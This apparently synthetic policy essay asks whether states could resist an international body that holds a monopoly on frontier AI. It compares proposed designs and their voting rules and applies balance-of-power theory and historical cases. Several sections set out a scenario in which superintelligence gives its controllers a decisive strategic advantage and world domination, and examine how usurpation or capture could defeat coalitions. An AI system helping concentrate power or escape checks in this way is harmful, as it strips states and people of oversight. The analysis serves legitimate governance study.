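# Whether states could rebalance against an international authority that holds superior AI

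## An authority with a monopoly on frontier AI, and what rebalancing against it would mean

Several proposals for AI governance would give one international body the sole right to develop frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Their proponents want to end a race in which companies and states skimp on safety for fear that a rival will get ahead. But a monopoly would also concentrate power. The body could abuse its position, or one member state could gain control of it, and other states would then need a way to check it. Balance-of-power theory, which studies how states respond to a power stronger than any of them, gives some reason to expect that they would try, but it is much less clear that they would succeed.

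Rebalancing here means action by states, alone or together, that restores their ability to refuse or reverse the body's decisions. Nobody has observed it, because the body does not exist, and as of early December 2026 no government is known to have proposed one. The closest official initiative is an appeal by the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, to keep the most advanced models under human control. It had the support of 22 leaders from 20 countries at its launch on 21 September 2026 (Office of the President of Finland, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri*, 2026). The signatories want to explore an international body that would set and enforce standards (Pajhwok Afghan News, *20 countries call for international body to oversee AI*, 2026). Stubb would prefer something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, and the appeal does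 not ask anyone to halt or slow research (DCNews, *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*), so development would stay where it is. The United States, China and India did not sign (*Donald Trump is trying to rename AI*, a column in the Indian Express). In late November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI asked AI companies to agree on limits to how intelligent their systems may become (Constantin, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026), which would also leave several developers in place. Everything known about how a monopoly might work therefore comes from academic papers and draft treaties that no state has adopted.

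### Three powers and how the designs distribute them

A hypothetical authority with a legal or actual monopoly on developing frontier AI would need three powers: exclusive development, monitoring and enforcement. Exclusive development means that only the authority may train models beyond some limit. Proposals usually define this limit as an amount of compute (the chips and computing time used to train and run AI), measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of a training run. Monitoring is the power to find out whether anyone else is crossing the limit, for example by tracking chips or inspecting data centres. Enforcement is the power to stop or punish those who do. Without monitoring and enforcement, the authority would have to rely on its members to police everyone, including themselves.

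The idea of giving an international authority a monopoly on a dangerous technology predates AI. In 1946 the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, a US government study, concluded that inspecting national atomic programmes could not make states secure, and recommended international control of the dangerous activities, including uranium mining. The plan failed, but *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) revives its logic as the "International Monopoly". Inspectors enforcing a monopoly need only ensure that nobody outside it can assemble enough chips, which is less intrusive than working out what each data centre is computing, as they must under a system of caps. The paper treats a monopoly as one option among several and says it is too early to tell which is most feasible.

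Two other designs are more specific. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed a single, highly secure institution with a moratorium on advanced AI development everywhere else. That proposal is now of historical interest. By June 2026 an essay attributed to Miotti, Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, called instead for an outright prohibition on AI vastly more capable than humans. The most detailed recent plan is "Intelsat for AGI", in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought. Intelsat was the intergovernmental consortium that ran communications satellites. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work people do. Forethought's definition also requires it to do that work more cheaply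 than people at any level of expertise.

| | MAGIC (Hausenloy and colleagues) | International Monopoly (Emery-Xu and colleagues) | Intelsat for AGI (Forethought) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the systems | The consortium; no voting rule | A body under international covenants; structure open | A board of governors whose votes follow equity |
| What members give up | Training above 10^24 FLOP | Independent access to some essential input, probably advanced chips | Training above 10^27 FLOP without the project's approval |
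| Who polices the limit | Member states, through cloud companies, mutual verification and export controls | The body, by controlling and tracking chip supply | The project, through approval, oversight and exclusion from AI-related trade |
| Who may join | All states, with narrower access to the research | All nations may benefit, subject to rules | Nine founders; others, including China, by buying equity |

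The thousandfold gap between the two compute limits matters a good deal for rebalancing. Under the lower limit of 10^24 FLOP, members would enter a crisis with models well behind the authority's. Even the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, already public in 2025, took roughly four times that amount. The higher limit would leave members more room, although Forethought would still require those that train above it to accept checks that their models cannot meaningfully automate AI research.

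Only Forethought proposes voting rules precise enough to analyse. The United States would hold 52% of the equity, and the other eight founders (Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) would share 15%. Another 10% would go to countries in good standing. Later members and companies could buy the remaining 23%, but companies' shares would carry no vote. Most questions need only a simple majority, so the United States could carry them alone. Major decisions, which include deployment, the release of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), enforcement and treaty amendments, need two-thirds of the votes. The main proposal also requires two-thirds of the founders to agree, which would let any four of the nine block a major decision, but the draft treaty text in the appendix omits this requirement.

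The United States holds 52% and all other holders together have 48%, so nothing can pass over American opposition. The two-thirds rule protects the other holders less than it appears to. If companies bought the whole 23% and the count left out their voteless shares, the United States would hold 52 of 77 votes, about 67.5%, and could meet the two-thirds threshold alone. The founders' separate consent would then be the only legal check left. Forethought defends the American majority on grounds of feasibility, arguing that the likely alternative is American dominance with no partners. It also proposes physical safeguards: data centres spread over the founders' territory, kill switches, and encrypted model weights that only two-thirds of the founders together could unlock.

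*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, proposes monitoring and enforcement without giving any authority exclusive development of frontier AI. It would ban all training above 10^24 FLOP, require approval and monitoring from 10^22 upwards, and forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside monitored facilities. An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would oversee the agreement, and its members could go as far as disrupting a violator's project. The draft mentions a jointly monitored AI project only as one possible condition for lifting the limits later. A state that broke free of this ban would be competing against frontier capabilities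 that the agreement tries to hold constant, whereas under a monopoly it would have to catch up with an authority that keeps improving its AI.

### How a project might become a government

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) makes the case for worrying about a monopoly in particular. The argument, set out below, concerns whichever project first builds AGI, international or not.

1. If developers can align AI with chosen instructions at all, the project must decide what its AGI is to obey. The most obvious arrangement gives the project's governing board the last word, including over changes to the rules. The board then controls the AGI and the systems that come after it.
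2. A large enough intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, would turn AGI into superintelligence within a short time.
3. Superintelligence would give the project a decisive strategic advantage, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to allow complete world domination, unless other actors checked it quickly.
4. At that point the project would determine what happens next. It could hand power back, for instance by publishing the model weights, but only if it chose to.

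The first step depends on a design choice, whether the board can rewrite the AI's constraints. Forethought's draft treaty calls for constraints that stop the AI from being loyal to any single country or person, and lets the board rewrite them by supermajority. If the board could not rewrite them, it would have less than ultimate control. The second and third steps are uncertain empirical claims. Forethought ties them to how fast AI progress would run, how long it could continue and how far the project could go without outside suppliers, and says that nobody currently knows any of the three. Its examples, which it labels speculative, include automating more than 99% of the economy, raising an army very rapidly and disarming other powers without bloodshed.

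An authority with superior AI might not be able to turn that capability into rule so easily. Emery-Xu and colleagues observe that an international scientific agency in charge of atomic research would have had no means of delivering a warhead, and suggest that an AI monopoly might likewise lack the physical forces to dominate anyone. How much this would protect members depends on how quickly the authority could acquire those forces. It would protect them little if superintelligence could design, build and field an army before they reacted, but a great deal if factories, mines and power stations still took years to build.

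The argument also includes the condition "unless other actors checked it quickly", and whether they could do so is the question at issue. The argument shows what follows if rebalancing fails, so citing it as evidence that rebalancing would fail is circular.

Forethought discusses who could check each kind of AI project. A company's own government can watch it and seize it. Against a national project, other countries could threaten war, or withhold essential components for making semiconductors, until they received the model weights. A multilateral project is harder to threaten because it has more military power, may contain the whole semiconductor supply chain and leaves fewer potential adversaries outside. Forethought still favours a multilateral project, since partner governments can resist if one of them turns authoritarian. Choosing one means accepting weaker outside checks in return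 for these internal ones, which is worthwhile only if the internal checks still work once the AI is powerful.

The note's author calls it work in progress from a line of research he does not plan to continue, and he holds its policy implications weakly. He says only that the world-government scenario makes certain features more desirable than they would otherwise be, and he leaves the overall verdict open. He also lists other possible futures, including one in which bottlenecks slow AI down and competitors soon catch up.

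A milder version of the worry appears in work on ending AI treaties. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, a workshop paper from July, Finke (2026) considers a global AI project as a possible condition for relaxing limits and concedes that it "could become a powerful entity in comparison to a single signatory state". Finke treats this mainly as a reason governments would hesitate to create the project. The comparison is with one state, and the project could be more powerful than any single member but weaker than several acting together.

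### Two dangers, two coalitions

Emery-Xu and colleagues name two ways a monopoly could go wrong. The body might usurp power for itself, or a state or group of states might capture it politically and shut the others out. The literature often calls both "concentration of power", but very different sets of states would be on the opposing side in each case.

If the authority's leadership stopped obeying its members, rebalancing would resemble owners trying to regain control of their agency. Every member, including the strongest, would have a grievance, so the coalition against the authority could in principle include all the world's armies and all the governments that host its data centres. The authority would have its AI, its staff and whatever it had managed to build.

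If a leading member captures the authority, the coalition against it loses its most useful ally to the other side. The captor would add its own armed forces, markets and alliances to the authority's AI, and it could offer individual members continued access in return for staying out of the coalition. Under Forethought's voting rules, an American capture would hardly need a coup, since Washington would control ordinary decisions from the first day. It would still have to seize control of the major decisions and the physical safeguards. If a MAGIC facility were in a small neutral country (the MAGIC paper suggests Singapore), the host could not defend it against a great power that decided to take it. These are inferences from the designs, and there is no case to test them on. They suggest that a safeguard against one danger can work badly against another, since a strong leading member could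 help members resist a usurping secretariat but is also the main threat in a capture.

### What counts as rebalancing, and what it would take

States might first try to correct a wayward authority lawfully, by voting to replace its leadership or change its mandate. This works only as long as the people who control the AI accept the result, and under the Intelsat plan it would not work against the United States at all. That plan is meant to be interim, with definitive arrangements due within five years of AGI or in 2045, whichever comes sooner. But if the intelligence explosion described in Forethought's other note occurred, five years could be far too long to wait, and the renegotiation would be between one party with superintelligence and others without it.

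Withdrawing from the treaty is different from rebalancing against the authority. Many arms-control and environmental treaties allow a party to leave after a notice period, according to Finke's survey, but the legal status of an exit can remain in dispute for decades. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the United Nations still does not recognise the withdrawal as legitimate. North Korea's freedom of action has come from its weapons. A state that left an AI monopoly would regain the right to train frontier models, but might have neither the models nor the chips to do so. In Forethought's draft, only members may buy frontier chips, and a former member that trained above the limit without permission would also lose AI-related trade. Leaving could therefore weaken a state before strengthening it. Members could rebalance without leaving if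 they gained enough leverage to make the authority back down.

To rebalance against the authority, states would need a motive, coordination, secrecy or speed, a means of damaging or replacing its power, and the ability to survive its response. They would need all five, so the risks of failure compound. If, purely for illustration, each requirement had a four-in-five chance of being met, given that the earlier ones had been, the whole effort would succeed about one time in three.

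States would not automatically be motivated to rebalance against the authority. Forethought would give non-members in good standing a share of profits, cheap access to AI and promises to respect their sovereignty, partly to discourage them from stealing models or racing. These benefits would also discourage them from resisting a real abuse, especially a gradual one that harmed some states before others. States that did want to resist would have to coordinate, and each would be tempted to let others take the risk. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that major powers have historically been unwilling to rely on uncertain coalitions of minor powers instead of developing technology themselves. This is not encouraging for a coalition of middling states that must trust one another against a much stronger opponent.

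Secrecy and speed can both help a coalition build a counterweight before the authority stops it. Emery-Xu and colleagues say that any scheme for catching treaty violators must compare the time needed to discover a violation, the time the violator needs to break out and the time in which others can disrupt it. If the authority goes wrong, it is the inspector and the coalition is the violator. Let b be the coalition's breakout time, which is the time it needs to turn the chips, expertise or models it has kept into a usable counterweight. Let d be the time until the authority discovers the effort, and r the further time it needs to stop it. The coalition finishes first only if b < d + r. Secrecy lengthens d, and national capacity held in reserve shortens b. Scher and colleagues think that if the world decommissioned its AI chips and the industry that makes them, a country might need a decade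 or more to rebuild the infrastructure, and no coalition could expect to hide for that long.

States could rebalance through a rival AI project, control over something the authority needs, or the ability to do it unacceptable damage. These means need not match the authority's AI, as long as they let states keep refusing its demands. The authority can still retaliate with sanctions, cyberattacks or force, and a counterweight that it can destroy in the first week would not restore the balance. A coalition that could withstand retaliation and keep its leverage would have much less need to build its counterweight in secret.

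## When balance-of-power theory predicts a counter-coalition

Kenneth Waltz, an American political scientist, gave balance-of-power theory its best-known modern form in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). Earlier writers had mostly treated the balance as a policy that prudent rulers should follow. Waltz argued that the position states are in causes balances to form, whether or not anyone wants them.

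1. States live under anarchy, which in this literature means only that no higher authority stands above them.
2. Each state wants, at the least, to survive.
3. No state can be certain what the others intend, or what they will intend later.
4. Each state must therefore look after its own security, and it cares how its power compares with that of others.
5. When one state becomes strong enough to endanger the rest, they build up their own strength (internal balancing) or ally with one another (external balancing), and power tends to return to a balance.

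John Mearsheimer notes in *Reckless States and Realism* that Waltz states only the assumptions about anarchy and survival. Uncertainty about intentions is implicit in Waltz, and Mearsheimer makes it explicit in his own theory. The prediction of a counter-coalition depends on this uncertainty, because a state that knew the strongest power would never harm it would have little reason to join a coalition against it. Members of an AI authority could not know that, even if they read its charter and got to know its board, because in ten years the board might consist of different people with far better AI.

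Balance-of-power theory describes a tendency of whole systems, with no timetable. In *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000), Waltz predicted that a disrupted balance would one day return, but admitted that he could not say when. He also declined to assume that states act rationally, and Mearsheimer thinks this leaves the theory poorly suited to explaining what particular states do. Members of an authority whose AI is improving might not be able to wait forty years for a balance to return, so a theory that is right in the long run could still be of little use to them.

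### Power and threat

Power alone is a poor predictor of some alliances. The United States was the strongest state in the world after 1945, yet Britain, France, West Germany and Japan all allied with it against the Soviet Union. In the 1980s Stephen Walt amended balance-of-power theory to account for this. He proposed that states balance against the most threatening state, which may not be the most powerful. How threatening a state looks depends on its total power, proximity, offensive capability and perceived intentions. Walt examined the alliance choices of Iran, Turkey, India and Pakistan and found that threat explained them better than power did.

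Nobody has measured how threatening an AI authority would be, so the scores below are inferences from the proposed designs. They cover an authority that works as intended and one that fails in either of the two ways described earlier.

| Source of threat | The authority keeps to its mandate | Its leadership usurps power | A leading member captures it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total power | Great in AI, small in people and arms | The same at first, then whatever it can build | The authority's AI plus the captor's economy and forces |
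| Proximity | Data centres in some member states, network links to nearly all | The same, with host states most exposed | The same, plus the captor's borders and overseas bases |
| Offensive capability | Low if it has no forces and restricts its AI | High in cyberspace, slower to develop elsewhere | High at once |
| Perceived intentions | Benign to members, doubtful to outsiders | Hostile to everyone, once they notice | Varies with each state's relations with the captor |

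Perceived intentions would probably be the last of Walt's four factors to change. An authority that shares profits and gives its members cheap access to AI looks harmless while it accumulates the power and offensive capability that would make it dangerous. Leaders planning to usurp power would also have a strong reason to keep looking harmless. Walt's theory therefore implies that a coalition would form late, after the abuse has become visible. Excluded states would probably react earlier than members, because they have less reason to trust the authority and get less from it.

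Balance-of-power theory is even harder to apply if one state captures the authority. If the United States did so, its allies might see no threat, just as Western Europe saw little threat in American power during the Cold War. They could be right, but they would be judging present American intentions, which could change.

### The arithmetic of coalitions

A coalition that wants to resist may still be too weak to succeed. *A Theory of the Balance of Power in International Systems* (Niou and Ordeshook, 1986) uses cooperative game theory, in which players can form binding coalitions, to work out when states survive. Leaders in the model want more resources but put their own country's survival first. Total resources are fixed at R, and the side with more of them defeats the other.

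The other actors can form a coalition that outweighs the strongest actor if and only if the strongest holds less than R/2, because together they hold the rest of R.

If four actors hold 40, 25, 20 and 15 per cent of all resources, the three weaker ones can together defeat the leader by 60 to 40. But the leader needs only one partner to win, since even the smallest gives it 55 against 45. If the smallest actor stays neutral, the two middle ones can still win by 45 to 40. If the actor with 20 stays neutral instead, the other two can only tie, and if the actor with 25 does, they lose. The leader can therefore concentrate on winning over or neutralising one actor, while its opponents can do without only the smallest, and only if it stays neutral.

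Niou and Ordeshook developed a surprising result for the boundary case, in which the leader holds exactly half of all power. Suppose the leader and the actor with 25 points agree to attack the smallest actor, which has 15. The victim can give 10 of its points to the leader, bringing the leader to 50. Any further gain would put the leader over half and leave all the others at its mercy, so its partner now has a reason to abandon the attack, and the victim survives with 5 points. In the model, then, states may rationally strengthen the leader until it holds exactly half, because at that point all the others have a reason to stop it from gaining more. This is reassuring only if everyone can tell when the leader has reached half. Governments cannot measure shares of power that precisely, especially when much of that power consists of software whose abilities they are still discovering.

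If the leader's share rises to 55 and the others shrink in proportion, to 18.75, 15 and 11.25, the other three hold 45 together. They can no longer match the leader even if they all unite, and the leader does not need partners. On these assumptions, the authority's members would have to act before its share passed half of the total.

In practice, the threshold moves away from one half because allies waste resources through poor coordination, and because superior AI could make each of the authority's soldiers, factories or hackers worth several of the coalition's. Let a be the authority's share of ordinary resources, e the fraction of its strength that a coalition can bring to bear, and m the number of ordinary units that each of the authority's units is worth. The coalition outweighs the authority only if e(1 − a) > ma, or equivalently a < e/(e + m). With e and m both equal to 1, the threshold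 is one half, as in the original model. If the coalition wastes a third of its strength, the threshold falls to 40 per cent, so the leader in the first example could already match all its opponents. If the coalition is perfectly efficient but AI triples the value of the authority's resources, the threshold is 25 per cent. These values are illustrative, and nobody has good estimates of e or m.

The result therefore depends on what counts as "usable" resources. An authority might own all of the world's frontier AI and still hold a small share of usable resources if it had no army and depended on others for electricity. It might also pass the threshold with a modest budget and staff if its AI multiplied the effect of its other resources. The model also concerns defeating an opponent, while rebalancing requires only the ability to refuse its demands, as states with nuclear weapons have done against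 much stronger opponents.

### Land powers and sea powers

Whether great powers have balanced against a leading state has depended heavily on what kind of power it was. Jack Levy and William Thompson (2007), in *Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing*, reported that great powers systematically balanced against land powers that came close to dominating Europe, but not against weaker leading land powers or against sea powers with comparable dominance of the global system.

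*Balancing on Land and at Sea* (Levy and Thompson 2010) compares five centuries of alliances in continental Europe, where dominance depended on armies, and in the global maritime system, where it depended on navies and trade. Counter-coalitions were frequent in Europe and much rarer at sea. In the maritime system, coalitions against the leading power were fewer and smaller when power was more concentrated. More states allied with the leading sea power than against it, and they did so in larger alliances. This is the reverse of what a simple reading of Waltz would suggest.

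In the familiar cases, coalitions formed against dominant land powers but usually not against dominant sea powers. European coalitions fought the Habsburgs, Louis XIV, Napoleon and, twice in the twentieth century, Germany. Britain had by far the strongest navy for most of the nineteenth century and faced no comparable alliance, and the United States came to dominate the Americas without a European coalition forming to stop it. One exception was the American War of Independence, when France, Spain and the Netherlands all fought Britain at once. Levy and Thompson's explanation is that sea powers are more interested in access to markets than in taking territory from other great powers. Navies are also poorly suited to occupying inland capitals such as Vienna or Moscow.

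Even the European successes were slow. Five coalitions against revolutionary and Napoleonic France failed between 1792 and 1809, and Austria, Prussia and Russia each made terms with Napoleon during those years. The sixth coalition defeated him in 1814. His opponents could try again after each failure because they kept territory, taxpayers and armies, and because none of Napoleon's gains made the next coalition hopeless. An authority with rapidly improving AI might be able to prevent a second attempt.

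### Systems that ended in domination

Modern Europe may be an unusual case. In 2007 William Wohlforth, Richard Little, Stuart Kaufman and their co-authors tested the theory outside it in an article, *Testing Balance-of-Power Theory in World History*, and a companion volume, *The Balance of Power in World History*. Their eight case studies covered more than 2,000 years and included Assyria and its neighbours, the Greek cities facing Persia, the rise of Rome, ancient India, China before unification, and East Asia from 1300 to 1900. For each, they asked whether states balanced against the strongest state and whether a balance survived. They concluded that the evidence did not fit any theory in which international systems tend towards balance. Several systems had ended under a single dominant power, and some had stayed that way for a long time.

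Balance-of-power theory makes a general claim, so a handful of lasting empires is enough to damage it. This holds even though the eight case studies are not a random sample and coding them involves judgment, such as whether a given alliance was aimed at the leader. The researchers found that factors outside the theory best explained the outcomes. These included whether a conqueror could administer what it took and whether the system was expanding, so that new powers could enter from its edges and upset the leader's position.

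Both findings, if they carry over, suggest that states would find it harder to balance against a global AI authority. European balancing often relied on powers at the edge of the continent or beyond it, such as Britain and Russia against Napoleon and the United States against Germany. A worldwide authority would leave no outside powers in reserve, although a narrower one that excluded China would leave at least one outside power. Governing conquered territory has usually required officials, garrisons and local collaborators, and AI that could do most cognitive work would reduce the need for at least the officials. These inferences extrapolate from agrarian empires to an institution nobody has built, so they deserve modest weight.

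Qin's unification of China is the best example of failed balancing. In the fourth century BC seven large states competed for survival under conditions very close to those in Waltz's premises. Qin, on the western edge, began reforms around 356 BC that tied land, rank and taxation to military service. Its neighbours understood the danger and formed alliances against it, including a coalition of five states in 318 BC, but Qin defeated that one and outlasted the others. It offered its opponents separate deals, bribed their ministers and attacked them one at a time. Between 230 and 221 BC it conquered Han, Zhao, Wei, Chu, Yan and finally Qi, which had stood aside while the others fell.

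The political scientist Victoria Tin-bor Hui argued in *War and State Formation in Ancient China and Early Modern Europe* (2005) that balancing competes with a second process, in which the would-be dominator strengthens itself and divides its opponents. In her account, Qin did both well, while European rulers often relied on loans, mercenaries and the sale of offices to wage war, which weakened their states over time. Europe's balance may therefore owe as much to the failings of its would-be conquerors as to the skill of the coalitions against them.

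Qin's early victories matter here because Qin did not yet outweigh its opponents. They had enough combined power to balance against it, but their coalitions repeatedly fell apart. In terms of the inequality above, e was low, and Qin worked to keep it low. An authority with superior AI might also be good at keeping e low, since it could study each coalition member's interests in detail and negotiate with all of them at once.

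Reviewing the debate in *The Balance of Power in the Balance*, Nexon judged that realists might at best save a "weak" variant of balance-of-power theory. He recommended studying balancing as a subject in its own right, without assuming that realist theory has already explained it. For this report, that means treating a counter-coalition as one possible response whose causes need explaining. The historical record does not support treating it as the default.

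### Whether superiority can be too great to balance

Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth have argued that past a certain point, more power for the leading state means less balancing, because no other state finds it worthwhile to begin. They developed the claim in *World Out of Balance* (2008) to explain why no great-power alliance had formed against the United States after the Cold War, even though it accounted for nearly half of world military spending at the time. As the leader grows, a coalition needs more members to match it, which makes agreement harder and gives each member more reason to leave the work to others. Internal balancing, in which a state builds up its own power, takes decades, and the leader can punish whoever starts first.

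If this account is right, other states become more likely to check a state as it approaches dominance, and less likely once it is dominant. An authority that began with a clear monopoly would skip the stage when a counter-coalition is most likely. Its members would have given it by treaty a degree of superiority that states have usually had to fight for.

Scholars accept that no alliance formed against the United States, but they dispute the reason. Waltz thought that other states would balance against it eventually, and called unipolarity, the dominance of a single great power, the least durable arrangement. Walt's theory suggests that the other powers did not see the United States as enough of a threat, and would have balanced against it if it had tried to conquer them. Levy and Thompson argue that states tend not to balance against sea powers such as the United States. Other scholars argue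 that states did resist, through "soft balancing" in diplomacy and international institutions, and cite French, German and Russian opposition to the invasion of Iraq in 2003. Brooks and Wohlforth replied that this was ordinary diplomatic disagreement.

The post-Cold War United States did not try to conquer another great power, so this single case cannot show whether cost deterred the other powers from forming a coalition or whether they did not feel threatened. The difference matters for an AI authority that starts to abuse its members. If cost was the deterrent, the authority would still face no coalition, but if the other powers had not felt threatened, abuse might produce one quickly.

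The most important later evidence is China's military growth since the 1990s, a substantial case of internal balancing against a leader that Brooks and Wohlforth considered beyond reach. It counts against a strong version of the threshold claim. But China had decades to grow, an economy open to world trade and considerable freedom to acquire foreign technology. If the authority controlled the chip supply and cut off states that trained frontier models without permission, its opponents would have none of these advantages in AI. The threshold could therefore hold for an authority with those powers even though it did not hold for the United States.

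### From equals under anarchy to an authority above its members

Waltz conceded that a theory no longer applies if the conditions it assumes have changed. An AI authority would change several of them. States would have founded it by consent, it would have no population or homeland of its own, and it would rank above its members in a hierarchy.

On Waltz's premises, states should refuse to give another body a monopoly on a decisive technology, even before it abuses that power, because they guard their sovereignty and try to be somewhat more powerful than their likely rivals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* describes states' unwillingness to agree as the standard realist objection to world government. If the authority came to exist anyway, its members would already have shown that they cared more about something else, perhaps the danger of unsafe AI or of losing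 a race. The same governments might be slow to rebalance later, for the same reasons. Unlike Napoleon's opponents, they would also have given up in advance the capability they most needed.

Because the authority would have no homeland, it would have no citizens who wanted land and no national grievances to avenge, which removes some of the usual reasons for conquest. It would also have no capital whose fall would end a war. But its data centres would be on its members' territory, which could make it much easier to attack than a state, at least until it could protect them. If a state captured the authority, this difference would largely disappear. The captor would have a population, borders and rivals like any other state, so the theory would apply to it fairly directly.

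Hierarchy is the hardest of the three to reconcile with the theory. Waltz's argument assumes anarchy, the absence of any higher authority, so strictly speaking it doesn't cover resistance to one. But a hierarchy created by treaty can have little power in practice. The United Nations Security Council can issue decisions that legally bind every member, but it has not ended anarchy, because it has no forces of its own and the strongest states can ignore or veto its decisions. In the early eighteenth century the Abbé de Saint-Pierre proposed a European federation that would make war on any member that defied its decisions. It would have relied entirely on its members' armies, so it could never have coerced most of them at once.

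The theory would therefore apply best to an authority that depended on its members for force. Those members would still effectively live under anarchy, so Waltz's reasoning would give them a motive to resist. As the authority gained the means to enforce its decisions alone, its members would have greater need of a coalition, but the premise of anarchy would become false and the theory would lose its basis for predicting one.

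Theorists disagree about the prospects for a world government. Waltz feared that opposition to it would bring incessant civil wars. Kant expected that laws would weaken as a government extended its reach, until a "soulless despotism" collapsed into anarchy. Alexander Wendt has argued that a world state with a monopoly on legitimate force is inevitable, because people and states struggle for recognition and only such a state could secure it. None of them predicts that members would combine in time to restore a balance. Kant's argument also assumes that distance weakens administration, and AI might well remove that limit.

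Parts of balance-of-power theory still apply to an international authority with superior AI. Members of a coalition can add their resources together whether or not there is an authority above them. Walt's claim that governments react to perceived threats probably still applies too, since it is about how leaders judge danger, although it implies that they would react late. But the theory no longer supports the expectation that a balance will return in time to be useful. That expectation was already weak for ordinary states, and it depends on there being no authority above them.

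At its founding, the authority would be more like a sea power than a land power. It would offer access to something valuable and would have little ability and no obvious wish to occupy territory. Going by Levy and Thompson's findings, most states would rather ally with it than resist it. If it acquired an army, or was captured by a state that had one, it would look more like a land power, and a counter-coalition should become more likely.

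The comparison with sea powers is less reassuring than it seems because the findings concern relations among great powers. Britain did not take Austria's territory, but the East India Company, a British trading corporation, conquered India. The Company had no population of its own there, yet Indian rulers did not combine against it for long enough to stop it. In 1798 the ruler of Hyderabad accepted an alliance with the Company, and the following year his troops helped it destroy Mysore. By 1818 it had also defeated the Marathas, the strongest remaining Indian power. Whether the authority's members would be in Austria's position or Hyderabad's depends on how far their own forces and technology had fallen behind.

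## Balancing, bandwagoning and the choices between them

States that face a much stronger power can usually do something other than fight it or surrender, but some of these options make it even stronger. For example, the ruler of Hyderabad allied with the East India Company, and the alliance at first protected him against stronger neighbours and brought him part of Mysore's territory. In 1800, he had to hand that territory to the Company to pay for the troops it kept in his state. Any attempt to rebalance against an AI authority would depend on how many of its members chose options that strengthened it.

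International relations scholars distinguish at least seven responses. The examples in the table are hypothetical, and a government could combine several of them.

| Response | What the state does | An example aimed at the authority |
|---|---|---|
| Internal balancing | Builds up its own strength | A member stockpiles chips and trains its own advanced model |
| External balancing | Allies with others against the stronger power | Six members promise to act together if the authority coerces any of them |
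| Soft balancing | Obstructs the stronger power through diplomacy and institutions | Members deny the authority the votes it needs to impose sanctions |
| Hedging | Avoids taking sides between competing powers and keeps a fallback | A member buys the authority's AI while funding research with a country outside it |
| Binding | Draws the stronger power into rules that limit how it can use its strength | Founders make their consent a condition of every major deployment |
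| Bandwagoning for safety | Sides with the stronger power to avoid harm | A threatened member surrenders its chips and informs on its neighbours |
| Bandwagoning for profit | Sides with the stronger power for gain | A member votes to expel a rival in return for the rival's data centre |

### Hard and soft balancing

Internal and external balancing together make up hard balancing. T. V. Paul, a political scientist at McGill University, argued in 2005 that major powers resort to it when they fear for their existence as independent states. Russia, China and India had little fear of this from the United States after the Cold War. Their nuclear weapons protected them, Washington had kept out of their secessionist conflicts, and the wars in Vietnam and Afghanistan had shown that even a superpower could not hold a hostile country for long. If Paul is right, governments would not arm or ally against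 an authority that sold useful services and otherwise left them alone, however good its AI was, unless they came to believe that it might take away their independence.

Governments with milder worries turn to soft balancing. *Soft Balancing against the United States* (Pape, 2005) describes this as using international institutions, economic statecraft and diplomacy to delay and frustrate a stronger power's policies without directly challenging its military strength. Pape thought it could prepare states for hard balancing later. Paul sets three conditions for soft balancing. The leading state worries the others but does not yet seriously threaten their sovereignty, it supplies economic and security goods that they cannot simply replace, and it cannot easily retaliate because the opposition is discreet or non-military. An authority with a monopoly on frontier AI would meet the second condition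 almost by definition. It might not meet the third, because it could punish a member by restricting access to its AI.

Paul's two main cases are Kosovo and Iraq. In 1999 Russia and China kept the United Nations from approving military action against Yugoslavia, but NATO bombed it anyway, with the support of almost every other European government. Russia then suspended its cooperation with NATO and held exercises with Armenia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Tajikistan, but the campaign continued. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the lack of UN approval led many potential allies to withhold troops. This made the occupation harder for the United States but did not prevent the invasion. In both cases the opponents could withhold legitimacy and some practical help, but the United States could act without either. Members of an AI authority would be in the same position if they could outvote it but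 controlled nothing it needed.

Brooks and Wohlforth (2005), in *Hard Times for Soft Balancing*, doubted that most of this behaviour was balancing. A government may obstruct a stronger state for reasons unrelated to that state's power, such as economic gain, a regional security problem, disagreement with a particular policy, or votes at home. Brooks and Wohlforth therefore ask whether the action would shift power or constrain the stronger state, and whether the government is willing to give up anything else it values to achieve this. They found that the best-known cases failed these tests. The Russian–Chinese treaty of 2001 contained no promise of mutual defence, and Russia sold arms to China and India mainly to keep its own arms industry alive. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the regional organisation that Russia and China had founded supported the American war on terror. Russia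 and China have grown much closer since then, so Brooks and Wohlforth's verdict on that partnership is out of date, but their tests are still useful.

A member that voted against the authority's plan to automate accountancy might be defending its independence, or it might only want to protect its accountants' jobs. This ambiguity would give the member some protection from retaliation, but it would also make it harder for other members to tell whether they could rely on it in a coalition.

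### Hedging and binding

Hedging appeals to governments that do not want to choose between powers. Kuik (2021), in *Getting hedging right*, defined it as seeking insurance when stakes and uncertainty are high, with a state avoiding taking sides and pursuing opposite measures towards competing powers. Kuik (2026), in *Theorizing Hedging*, argued that it is the most common behaviour of states that are not great powers. Lim and Cooper, in *Reassessing hedging*, would narrow the definition to exclude acts in which a government gives nothing up, since these involve no security choice.

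All these definitions assume more than one power. Under a worldwide monopoly there would be no second supplier of frontier AI, so hedging, the strategy that small and middle-sized states use most, would largely disappear. If China stayed outside the authority, members could hedge between the two, but a member caught doing so might lose its chips and its access to AI-related trade. States that could no longer hedge safely would have to resist or comply. It is hard to predict which they would choose, because most have spent decades avoiding such choices.

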